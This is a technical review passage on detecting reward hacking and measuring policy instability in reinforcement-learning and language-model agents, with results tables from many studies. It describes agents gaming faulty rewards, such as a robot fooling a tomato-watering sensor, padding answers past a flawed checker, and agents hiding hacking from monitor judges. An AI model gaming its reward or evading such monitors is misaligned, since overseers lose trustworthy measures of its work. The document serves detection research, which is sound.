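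Their example is a car on a coastal road. The trusted policy never swerves, while a new policy has a 1% chance of swerving off the cliff on each step of a 100-step trip. In any situation on the road, the two policies' action distributions differ by a total variation distance of only 0.01. But 63% of the new policy's trips end off the cliff, and the car is a wreck on 37% of all steps, so the total variation distance between the occupancy measures is about 0.37.

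This disaster would barely show in an action profile. A car can go off the cliff only once per trip, so swerves make up 0.6% of all steps. If the log keeps recording "straight ahead" after the crash, the profile would be 99.4% straight and 0.6% swerve, compared with 100% straight for the trusted car.

The occupancy measure also limits how much harm a policy can do. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the difference between two policies' average rewards can't exceed the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancy measures. This holds for any such reward function, including one nobody has written down. The equivalent limit based on differences in the policies' action choices is weaker by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99, because one different choice can affect every later step.

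The revised paper adds a formal definition of reward hacking. The definition starts from a proxy reward whose correlation with the true reward is r over the situations and actions the trusted policy produces. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, restates the definition: a policy that maximises such a proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the trusted policy. A positive correlation alone offers little protection, since Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the two rewards were strongly correlated.

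Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the trusted policy and in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. The χ² divergence measures the distance between the two occupancy measures, with extra weight on situations that the trusted policy rarely reaches. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by 0.4. If χ² is 0.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.125. If χ² is 1, the true reward could fall by up to 0.25.

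If the new policy reaches a situation that the trusted policy never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee. This would happen with the blinking platforms in Q*bert if the trusted player had never seen them, but it would also happen with a useful strategy that nobody had tried before.

The researchers also proved that penalties on action choices can't provide this kind of guarantee. For any divergence in a broad family that includes Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon, and for any way of scaling it, there is an environment in which a policy improves the penalised score but earns less true reward than the trusted policy. This is a worst-case result, so designers can't use it to estimate how often the problem occurs.

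### Results in four simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested both distances in four simulators. Three came from the 2022 study. The fourth, adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), was a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. If the robot stands at a sprinkler, it sees all the tomatoes as watered and collects a high proxy reward, although the plants stay dry.

The study divided every training run into ten segments and counted a segment as reward hacking if the policy had a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the trusted policy. It then calculated how well each distance separated the hacking segments from the rest.

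| Simulator | AUROC, choices in the same states | AUROC, occupancy measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 89% | 100% |
| Traffic | 98% | 100% |
| Glucose | 79% | 99% |
| Pandemic | 82% | 94% |

The occupancy measure did better in every simulator. The 98% for choices in traffic is surprising because the 2022 detectors based on mean distance managed only 53–55% on the same exploit, stopping on the ramp. The policies tested may explain the difference. According to the revised paper, each training run in the traffic, glucose and pandemic experiments starts from a copy of the trusted policy, so a policy that hasn't learned to exploit the reward may still be close to it. Pan and colleagues compared separately trained networks of different sizes, which can differ from the trusted policy for many harmless reasons. Competition entries are more like these networks, so an organiser shouldn't expect scores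 near 100%.

The next table shows the true reward that policies earned with each penalty. Designers must normally choose the penalty's strength without knowing the true reward, so the researchers tried the simple rule of choosing the strength at which the distance to the trusted policy falls most sharply. Higher values are better, and those for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Simulator | Trusted policy | No penalty | Penalty on choices | Penalty on occupancy |
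|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 4.59 | 6.84 |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −55.10 | −1.25 |
| Glucose | −72.64 | −599.02 | −459.92 | −181.65 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −23.10 | −11.88 |

With this rule, the penalty on choices left every policy worse than the trusted one. The occupancy penalty improved on the trusted policy in three simulators but not in glucose, where the true reward was two and a half times as bad. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the rule's results as close to those of the best possible penalty strength, but that isn't true in glucose, where the best strength gave −48.88.

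When the researchers used the true reward to choose the penalty strength, the two penalties scored much closer together in the traffic simulator, at −1.33 for action choices and −1.25 for occupancy. Much of the occupancy penalty's advantage in that simulator is that designers can find a good strength without seeing the true reward. In the glucose simulator, the occupancy penalty stayed clearly ahead even when both used their best strengths, scoring −48.88 against −73.38 for action choices.

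The glucose simulator also shows that whether a pattern of actions is an exploit depends on the true reward. In their 2022 study, Pan and colleagues took the position of a patient with little money, so they treated expected cost as the true reward and health as the proxy. An emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit for every 4,200 units or so. Their larger networks lowered the health risk but used so much insulin that the total cost rose. Laidlaw and colleagues later treated health as the true reward and the cost of treatment as the proxy. A policy that gives generous doses could therefore count as an exploit in the 2022 study and as good treatment in the later one.

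Evaluators can also compare a policy with a known exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues trained new policies to differ as much as possible from one that had hacked the reward, penalizing similarity in either occupancy or action choices. In the tomato grid, the occupancy penalty raised the true reward from 2.35 to 5.59, while the action penalty lowered it to 1.98. The action penalty did better in the glucose and pandemic environments.

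### When improvements look as unusual as exploits

A new policy that is far from a trusted one may be cheating, or it may be much better. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether occupancy penalties can separate the two cases. It used four gridworlds, including a version of the tomato task, with ten training runs for each. Every run produced a trusted policy, an exploit trained on the faulty reward and an improved policy trained on the true reward. In many cases, no penalty strength λ ranked the improved policy above both of the others.

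An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the trusted policy's observed return is 10, the improvement returns 14 at a distance of 0.4, and the exploit returns 30 at a distance of 0.5. The improvement beats the trusted policy only if 14 − 0.4λ > 10, so λ must be below 10. It beats the exploit only if 14 − 0.4λ > 30 − 0.5λ, so λ must be above 160. No penalty strength λ meets both conditions, so the improvement never ranks first.

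This is stronger evidence against the penalty than against detection. In the example, a detector that flagged any policy more than 0.45 from the trusted policy, regardless of its return, would classify both policies correctly. Detection fails only if improvements are at least as far from the trusted policy as exploits are, or if the evaluator doesn't know where to set the threshold. The second problem is likely to be common, because setting a threshold requires examples of both improvements and exploits.

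### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work still covers games and robot simulators. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) ran automated detectors for six kinds of hacking on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments. Their countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled scenarios. They expected more difficulty in practice, where false alarms cause problems and agents adapt to the detectors.

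Most of the newer studies concern language models. In ordinary chatbot training, the Kullback–Leibler penalties on choices and on occupancy are equal. Laidlaw and colleagues showed that this is true when the environment is deterministic and only one sequence of actions leads to each situation. Text generation meets both conditions because each situation is the text so far. An agent whose commands can have unpredictable results doesn't meet the first condition.

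A language model's action profile would have to count either words or types of command, and neither count is likely to reveal much. A command that edits a file, for example, may repair a program or disable its tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls detection from simple visit frequencies "inherently insufficient" for current models and recommends examining meaning and internal states. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) still uses a trusted reference, but compares internal representations. It flags a response as a likely hack if the response's representation is an outlier among those from the model before reinforcement learning.

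The full sequence of actions holds much more information than each action's share of the total. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) collects 3,632 exploits by agents working at the command line. It used the language model GPT-5.4 to rate how suspicious each run looked, first with the agent's written reasoning and then with only its commands and their results.

| What the judge saw | AUROC | Exploits caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
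|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and actions | 97% | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to hide mentions of hacking | 95% | 62% |
| Actions and results only | 92% | 44% |

Most of a judge's alarms can still be false at an AUROC of 92%. If 100 of 10,000 runs contain an exploit, the judge given only actions and results would flag 44 of them along with 495 honest runs, so only 8% of its alarms would be correct.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network to detect exploits on the same collection, using the versions with rewritten reasoning. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 83% of exploits, compared with 71% for a language-model judge on the same test runs, and each check was about 10,000 times cheaper. The network learned from labelled examples, so this result doesn't establish that it would recognise a new kind of exploit.

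*BenchShield* (2026) reports a much worse result. A language model saw the task, the agent's actions and the outcome for each of 40 runs, and had to decide whether the run was an exploit. It was right 36.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It missed 65% of the exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. The sample is small and the tasks differ from those in *Terminal Wrench*, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers say the model did poorly because a run shows what the agent tried but not whether the attempt affected the score. To determine that, an evaluator also needs the grader's code and a record of how the grader reached its result.

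Detectors may also do well on one dataset and fail on another. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines 92,761 examples from parts of eleven public datasets and keeps whole sources out of training so that researchers can test for this. Detectors that read complete runs can detect many known kinds of exploit, but none of these studies supports detecting them from action shares alone.

### A trusted reference and a separate measure of success

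Calling an action profile unusual requires a trusted reference to compare it with. The reference should be a policy whose behaviour people have watched and found acceptable, and it should play the same episodes, with actions grouped the same way. A no-op or random policy is unsuitable because it does not show how an honest player behaves. Idle policies can still test the scoring rule, and *Avalon-M1* (2026) recommends checking that do-nothing and constant policies score about zero.

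The evaluator also needs a measure of the intended outcome that doesn't depend on the score. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes one, a performance function hidden from the agent. Standard agents learned to earn the visible reward in these grids but did badly on the hidden function. The measure must also not share the flaw that the agent may be exploiting. In the tomato grid, a count of watered tomatoes based on the robot's own view would be as wrong as the reward, because the sprinkler makes every plant look watered.

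Arunkumar V and Gandhudi (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured how much a score can differ from what it is meant to capture. They trained models to give reasons for decisions about access permissions, where a program can list every correct reason and so measure accuracy exactly. One flawed checker let models raise their scores by padding their answers. Its score reached 0.940, which alone would have made training look successful, but the true accuracy of the reasons fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 held-out episodes.

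When no exact measure exists, developers can hide some tests from the agent. *EvilGenie* (2025) applies this to programming, where a solution that exploits the visible tests should fail the hidden ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known loopholes in a task so a program can record when an agent uses one. This method detects only the planted loopholes, whereas hidden tests can also expose unexpected ones.

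An honest solution can fail a hidden test, so a failure doesn't prove cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) therefore separates confirmed reward hacking from other "unearned passes", in which the grader accepted something that didn't solve the task. A competition could use the same distinction to correct a score without accusing the entrant of using an exploit.

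A boat race shows how the two kinds of evidence fit together. The figures are invented.

| Policy | Score | Races finished | Share of left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted racer | 100 | 98% | 30% |
| Entry A | 120 | 0% | 65% |
| Entry B | 120 | 100% | 65% |
| Entry C | 120 | 0% | 31% |

A and B have unusual action profiles, but the finishing rate points to A and C, which outscore the trusted racer without ever completing the course. B may have found a better way to race, and C may be shuttling between two groups of targets with a normal mix of turns. An evaluator who relied on the profile would suspect B, but not C, of exploiting the scoring.

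The profile is still useful for A, because it helps the evaluator decide what to look for in the recordings. If they show the boat circling in a lagoon, the evaluator can stop the lagoon's targets from reappearing and run all four policies again. A's score should then fall sharply, while the trusted racer's should barely change.

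## Unstable policies with steady action profiles

A policy is stable if it keeps making the same choices in the same situations. An unstable policy flips between actions from one step to the next within an episode. Its choices can drift between checkpoints (saved versions) during training, and repeating the whole training run can produce a policy that behaves differently. The action profile can stay the same in all these cases, because it counts how often a policy chose each action but not when or in which situation.

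### Four states with one profile

Suppose an agent passes through four states in a fixed cycle regardless of its actions, so it visits each equally often. An early checkpoint chooses left, left, right, right in the four states, and a later one chooses right, right, left, left. The action has changed in every state, but the agent still goes left half the time.

It also helps to measure the switching rate, which is the share of steps on which the action differs from the previous one, and disagreement, which is the share of states in which two policies choose different actions.

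| Choices in states 1 to 4 | Share of Left | Switching rate | Disagreement with the early checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left, right, right (early) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Right, right, left, left (later) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Left, right, left, right | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Coin toss in every state | 50% | 50% on average | 50% on average |

If the evaluator computes both profiles on the same states, a change in profile gives a minimum for how much the policy changed. The total variation distance between the profiles can't exceed the fraction of states in which the policy's action changed. For example, if the share of Left rises from 50% to 60%, the policy must have changed in at least 10% of the states. If the share stays the same, the policy may still have changed in some of them.

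The profile of a fixed policy can also shift. If a new opponent keeps the agent in states 1 and 2 80% of the time, the early checkpoint will go left on 80% of steps, though its rule hasn't changed. A longer episode can also shift the profile, and the profiles of the CAGE Challenge 2 defenders varied with both the attacker and the episode length. Running both versions of a policy on the same recorded states distinguishes a changed policy from a change in the states it visits, because two versions of an unchanged policy will choose the same actions.

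### Flipping from step to step

A switching rate needs a baseline. A policy that draws each action independently with shares p(a) switches on

1 − Σₐ p(a)²

of steps. That is 50% for a coin toss, and 18% for the defender in the intrusion example that restores on a random tenth of steps. A policy far above its baseline tends to alternate, and one far below it tends to hold each action for several steps.

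A high switching rate isn't necessarily a fault. The defender that restores on exactly the 10 intrusion steps correctly switches about 20 times in 100 steps if the intrusions are spread out. An evaluator can find unwanted flipping by counting only the switches that occur when the observation has hardly changed.

Robot controls usually take continuous values, such as motor power, so the size of each change matters too. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a measure based on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into oscillations of different frequencies:

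Sm = (2 / (n · fₛ)) · Σᵢ Mᵢ fᵢ.

Here fᵢ is the i-th of n frequencies, Mᵢ is the strength of the oscillation at that frequency, and fₛ is the number of control steps per second. Stronger or faster oscillation raises Sm, so lower values mean smoother control. A motor command that alternates between zero and full power spends half its steps at each, whether it switches every step or every hundred steps. The histogram of commands is the same in both cases, but Sm is much higher when the command switches every step.

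The researchers also developed a training penalty called CAPS, which discourages a policy from changing its action much between consecutive steps and from acting differently in similar states. They tested it on a real quadrotor drone against the earlier learned controller Neuroflight and a conventional PID feedback controller.

| Controller | Sm × 1,000 | Current (amps) | Tracking error (degrees per second) |
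|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroflight | 4.3 | 22.87 | 5.19 |
| PID | 0.4 | 8.07 | 5.01 |
| PPO with CAPS | 0.16 | 4.86 | 9.28 |

Neuroflight and PID followed the pilot's commands almost equally well, so the tracking error did not reveal the oscillation. But Neuroflight had more than ten times PID's Sm and drew nearly three times the current. Mysore and colleagues report that such oscillation could overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable. CAPS drew 79% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% higher, which the researchers considered acceptable for flight. The CAPS figures are averages over ten trained agents, while the Neuroflight figures come from its developers' best agent.

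This behaviour can occur without complicated physics. In a one-dimensional task, the agent saw its distance from a target and could correct it exactly by outputting that distance. Trained agents instead behaved almost like an on-off switch and oscillated around the target. On four standard simulated tasks, CAPS lowered the average Sm for all four training algorithms, although some of the reductions were small compared with the variation between agents. It sometimes lowered the return as well. On a pendulum task, CAPS lowered TD3's Sm from 43.9 to 5.9 (again multiplied by 1,000) and its return from −153 to −173.

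### Repeating an episode's actions in order

The switching rate depends only on neighbouring steps. To find out whether a player repeats a longer plan, an evaluator can compare the whole action sequences of two episodes. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learn2Play Bench* for people and language-model agents playing text games with unfamiliar rules. The agents' networks didn't change between episodes, but most agents kept some record of what had happened earlier.

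For sequences a and b, the similarity is

2M / (|a| + |b|),

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the sequences and M is the total length of the blocks that match in order. An episode of 50 lefts followed by 50 rights has the same profile as one of 50 rights followed by 50 lefts, but their similarity is only 0.5.

The comparison covered games that stayed the same from one episode to the next. Agents repeated more of their previous episode than people did. The average similarity between consecutive episodes was 0.658 for agents (918 pairs) and 0.538 for people (150 pairs). After a drop in score, people set a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39, and agents did so 52 times out of 238.

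Li and colleagues suggest that people explored more varied strategies while agents tended to reuse reliable ones. The similarity figures fit this explanation, but the recovery rates are weak evidence. The gap between 33% and 22% would be only about 1.4 standard errors even if every observation were independent, and many observations come from the same players. The human group included only the three players with the highest peak scores in each game, which may favour people who experimented. All the agents used one model, Claude Opus 5, with six ways of handling memory, including one that kept nothing between episodes. Repetition also isn't always bad, since a player who has found the best plan should repeat it.

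Sequence similarity also doesn't account for the situations in which a player acts. Over 100 steps, the early and later checkpoints in the four-state example produce the same sequence shifted by two steps. The similarity between their sequences is 0.98, although the checkpoints choose opposite actions in every state. Detecting that kind of change requires comparing their actions state by state.

### Policy churn during training

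In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly a policy's choices change while it learns. They studied DoubleDQN and R2D2, two agents that estimate the value of each action and normally choose the one with the highest estimate. They compared two versions of a policy by taking the total variation distance between the versions' action probabilities in each state. If both versions always take their preferred action, this distance is 1 in states where that action has changed and 0 elsewhere, so its average is the share of states where the preferred action changed.

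DoubleDQN and R2D2 both keep an older copy of their network to stabilise training. The researchers waited until this copy was exactly one update behind, ran both networks on batches of stored experience, and compared their preferred actions. Across 15 Atari games, one update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. A DoubleDQN update uses only 32 stored transitions, so most of the affected states weren't in the training batch.

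A single update was measured to change an agent's preferred action in about 10% of states. At that rate, an agent trained for ten million updates changes its preferred action a million times per state on average. In an informal survey, more than 50 practitioners estimated how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and their median answer was 1,000.

Much of this churn doesn't improve the policy. In Pong, about 5% of preferences still changed with each update late in training, when performance had levelled off. Schaul and colleagues explain that many policies can earn the same return. For example, moving up and then left leads to the same place as moving left and then up. Most changes were between actions that weren't equivalent, so duplicate actions were not the main cause. The CAGE Challenge 2 defenders were similarly free to choose among penalty-free actions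 on quiet steps.

Churn persisted when the researchers held the training data fixed, and when they used observed returns as learning targets instead of the agent's own value estimates. It dropped sharply when they restricted learning to a linear function. They concluded that the likely cause is noisy updates to a deep network, in which a change made for one state can affect all the others.

If a single update changes the preferred action in 9% of a set of states, each action's frequency across that set can shift by at most 9 percentage points, and won't shift at all if the changes cancel out. Checkpoints further apart may differ much more. In a simplified example with two actions, where each state's preferred action has an independent 10% chance of flipping at every update, the policies before and after ten updates would disagree in about 45% of states. Real changes probably occur mostly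 where two actions have nearly equal estimated values, so disagreement would grow more slowly.

Churn can also be useful during training, because an agent whose preferences keep changing tries more actions. DoubleDQN often learned well even without its usual random actions. When the researchers also reduced churn in its behaviour, by letting the older copy of the network choose the actions, performance collapsed in most games. A submitted policy doesn't churn during a competition, because its network stops changing when training ends. But the entrant's choice of checkpoint can affect how the policy plays, and an action profile from one checkpoint may not describe the next.

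### Later work on churn

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, measured churn on a reference set of states outside the training batch and found it in three common algorithms, PPO, TD3 and SAC. PPO limits how much the policy may change in each round of training, but only in the states in the current batch, so its choices in other states can change by more.

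Their method, CHAIN, penalises changes on a second batch of states while the agent learns from the first. It improved the return in most of their experiments. In a simulated four-legged walking task, for example, PPO with a network four times the usual width scored 3,014 without the penalty and 4,917 with it. This result and the finding that churn helps exploration can both hold if an agent needs only a little churn. Schaul and colleagues found that refreshing the acting network about once every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit.

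*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) traces a failure of PPO in Four Rooms, a small navigation task, to a related problem. PPO changed its policy based on poor early value estimates, and the new policy avoided the areas where it could have gathered the data to correct them. Around iteration 80, the agent forgot much of what it had learned. The paper's alternative method keeps the policy fixed until the value estimates settle.

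An evaluator can measure drift between checkpoints by saving a set of states from many episodes, running each checkpoint on them, and reporting the share of states where the checkpoints choose different actions. If the policies choose actions at random, the evaluator should compare their action probabilities rather than the sampled actions. A policy that picks one action 60% of the time and another 40% would match an identical copy of itself on only 52% of draws. With 400 independently chosen states, a disagreement of 10% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

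Disagreement between checkpoints doesn't show whether the change matters. To find out, the evaluator could start the simulator from states where the checkpoints choose different actions and try both, as in the test proposed for the firefighting winners.

### Falling and rising entropy

Recent work on language-model agents often tracks the entropy of the policy's choices in each situation, the H(A | S) term from the beginning of the report. This entropy can fall to zero while the profile stays the same. In the four-state example, a policy that picks Left or Right with equal probability has one bit of entropy in each state. If training makes it always choose Left in the first two states and Right in the last two, the entropy drops to zero, but the share of Left remains 50%.

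*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. The cause is a feedback loop in which training makes rewarded actions more likely, so the agent tries fewer alternatives and has less chance of finding a better one.

A fall in entropy can also mean that the agent has learned what to do. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on long tasks, therefore reports a collapse only when entropy keeps falling while the reward stays flat. Training then returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes with a lower learning rate and a larger bonus for varied choices. A collapsed agent could still produce long runs with many tool calls, so simply counting its actions would not reveal the collapse.

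Training can also fail while entropy rises. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) studies language models trained on automatically checked rewards. In runs prone to collapse, entropy rose sharply as the reward began to collapse. Holding back the updates predicted to raise entropy most made training more stable, while holding back those predicted to lower it most made training collapse sooner. An alarm for low entropy alone would miss these failures.

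As with disagreement, measuring entropy on fixed states keeps a change in the situations an agent meets from being mistaken for a change in its policy. *ENVS* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, sampled eight actions from each policy in each of 54 held-out states. Actions were more varied than the original model's after training with the paper's own supervised method, and less varied after training with ARPO, a reinforcement-learning method.

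### Different policies from repeated training

Retraining an agent with the same method can produce a different policy with a similar score. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 18 control tasks with 10 random seeds each. Standard methods achieved high returns, but their policies differed greatly between seeds. In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, one policy started with a small hop, another with a walk, and a third with a medium hop followed by a larger jump.

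They measured this by taking pairs of policies from different runs and averaging the divergence between their choices:

V = E[ D(πᵢ(· | s), πⱼ(· | s)) ].

D can be any measure of the difference between two action distributions, and the experiments used a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence. The states s are those that the trained policies reach, pooled over all runs.

Their method, QED, makes a policy's choices more random wherever two value estimates within the same run disagree. This reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold, with little loss of return at suitable settings. At the strictest setting, the return fell by about 5% with one base algorithm and more than 10% with the other. Randomness alone can lower the divergence, since two policies that choose uniformly at random have a divergence of zero. Hussing and colleagues therefore also compared the actions the policies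 took, and these became more similar too. They advise reporting the return alongside the divergence, because a method that always produced the same constant policy would be perfectly consistent, however low its return.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) reports a real case close to the four-state example. Eight separately trained policies balanced a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. On fresh states, they agreed on 51.4% of choices, about what chance would give. Four of the eight reached the maximum return of 500. To do that, a policy must push left and right almost equally often, or the cart would run off its track, so these four must have had nearly identical action profiles. But the 51.4% covers all eight policies, so some of the disagreement may come from the weaker ones.

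Liu also summarised each policy as a set of rules, each linking a range of positions and speeds to an action. When two policies were compared, an average of 56% of the rules found in either one appeared in both. Even conditional action frequencies can therefore hide disagreement between policies if each "situation" covers too many states.

Sometimes the difference between runs would be obvious from the profiles. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained robot arms to imitate recorded movements, which is not reinforcement learning but raises the same problem. Four training seeds of the model SmolVLA succeeded on 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts, and differed mainly in whether the arm started moving at all. A separate profile for each seed would show different shares of steps without movement, while an average over the seeds would hide this.

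The runs need different seeds to reveal this variation. In *GzDRL* (2026), a training system for simulated robots, five runs with the same seed produced identical policies, while five runs with different seeds produced five different policies whose final returns had a standard deviation of about 7% of the average. *LocusRL* (2026) points out that testing one policy on more episodes doesn't reveal the variation either, because it adds no new training run.

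Competition organisers usually receive only one trained policy per entry, so they can't measure how much policies vary between training runs. They could ask entrants to submit several policies trained from different seeds, then publish each policy's profile and how much the policies disagree on a shared set of states. In the 2026 audit, the retrained versions of KEEP had average returns ranging from −317 to −190, which suggests that this would be worthwhile for network defence.
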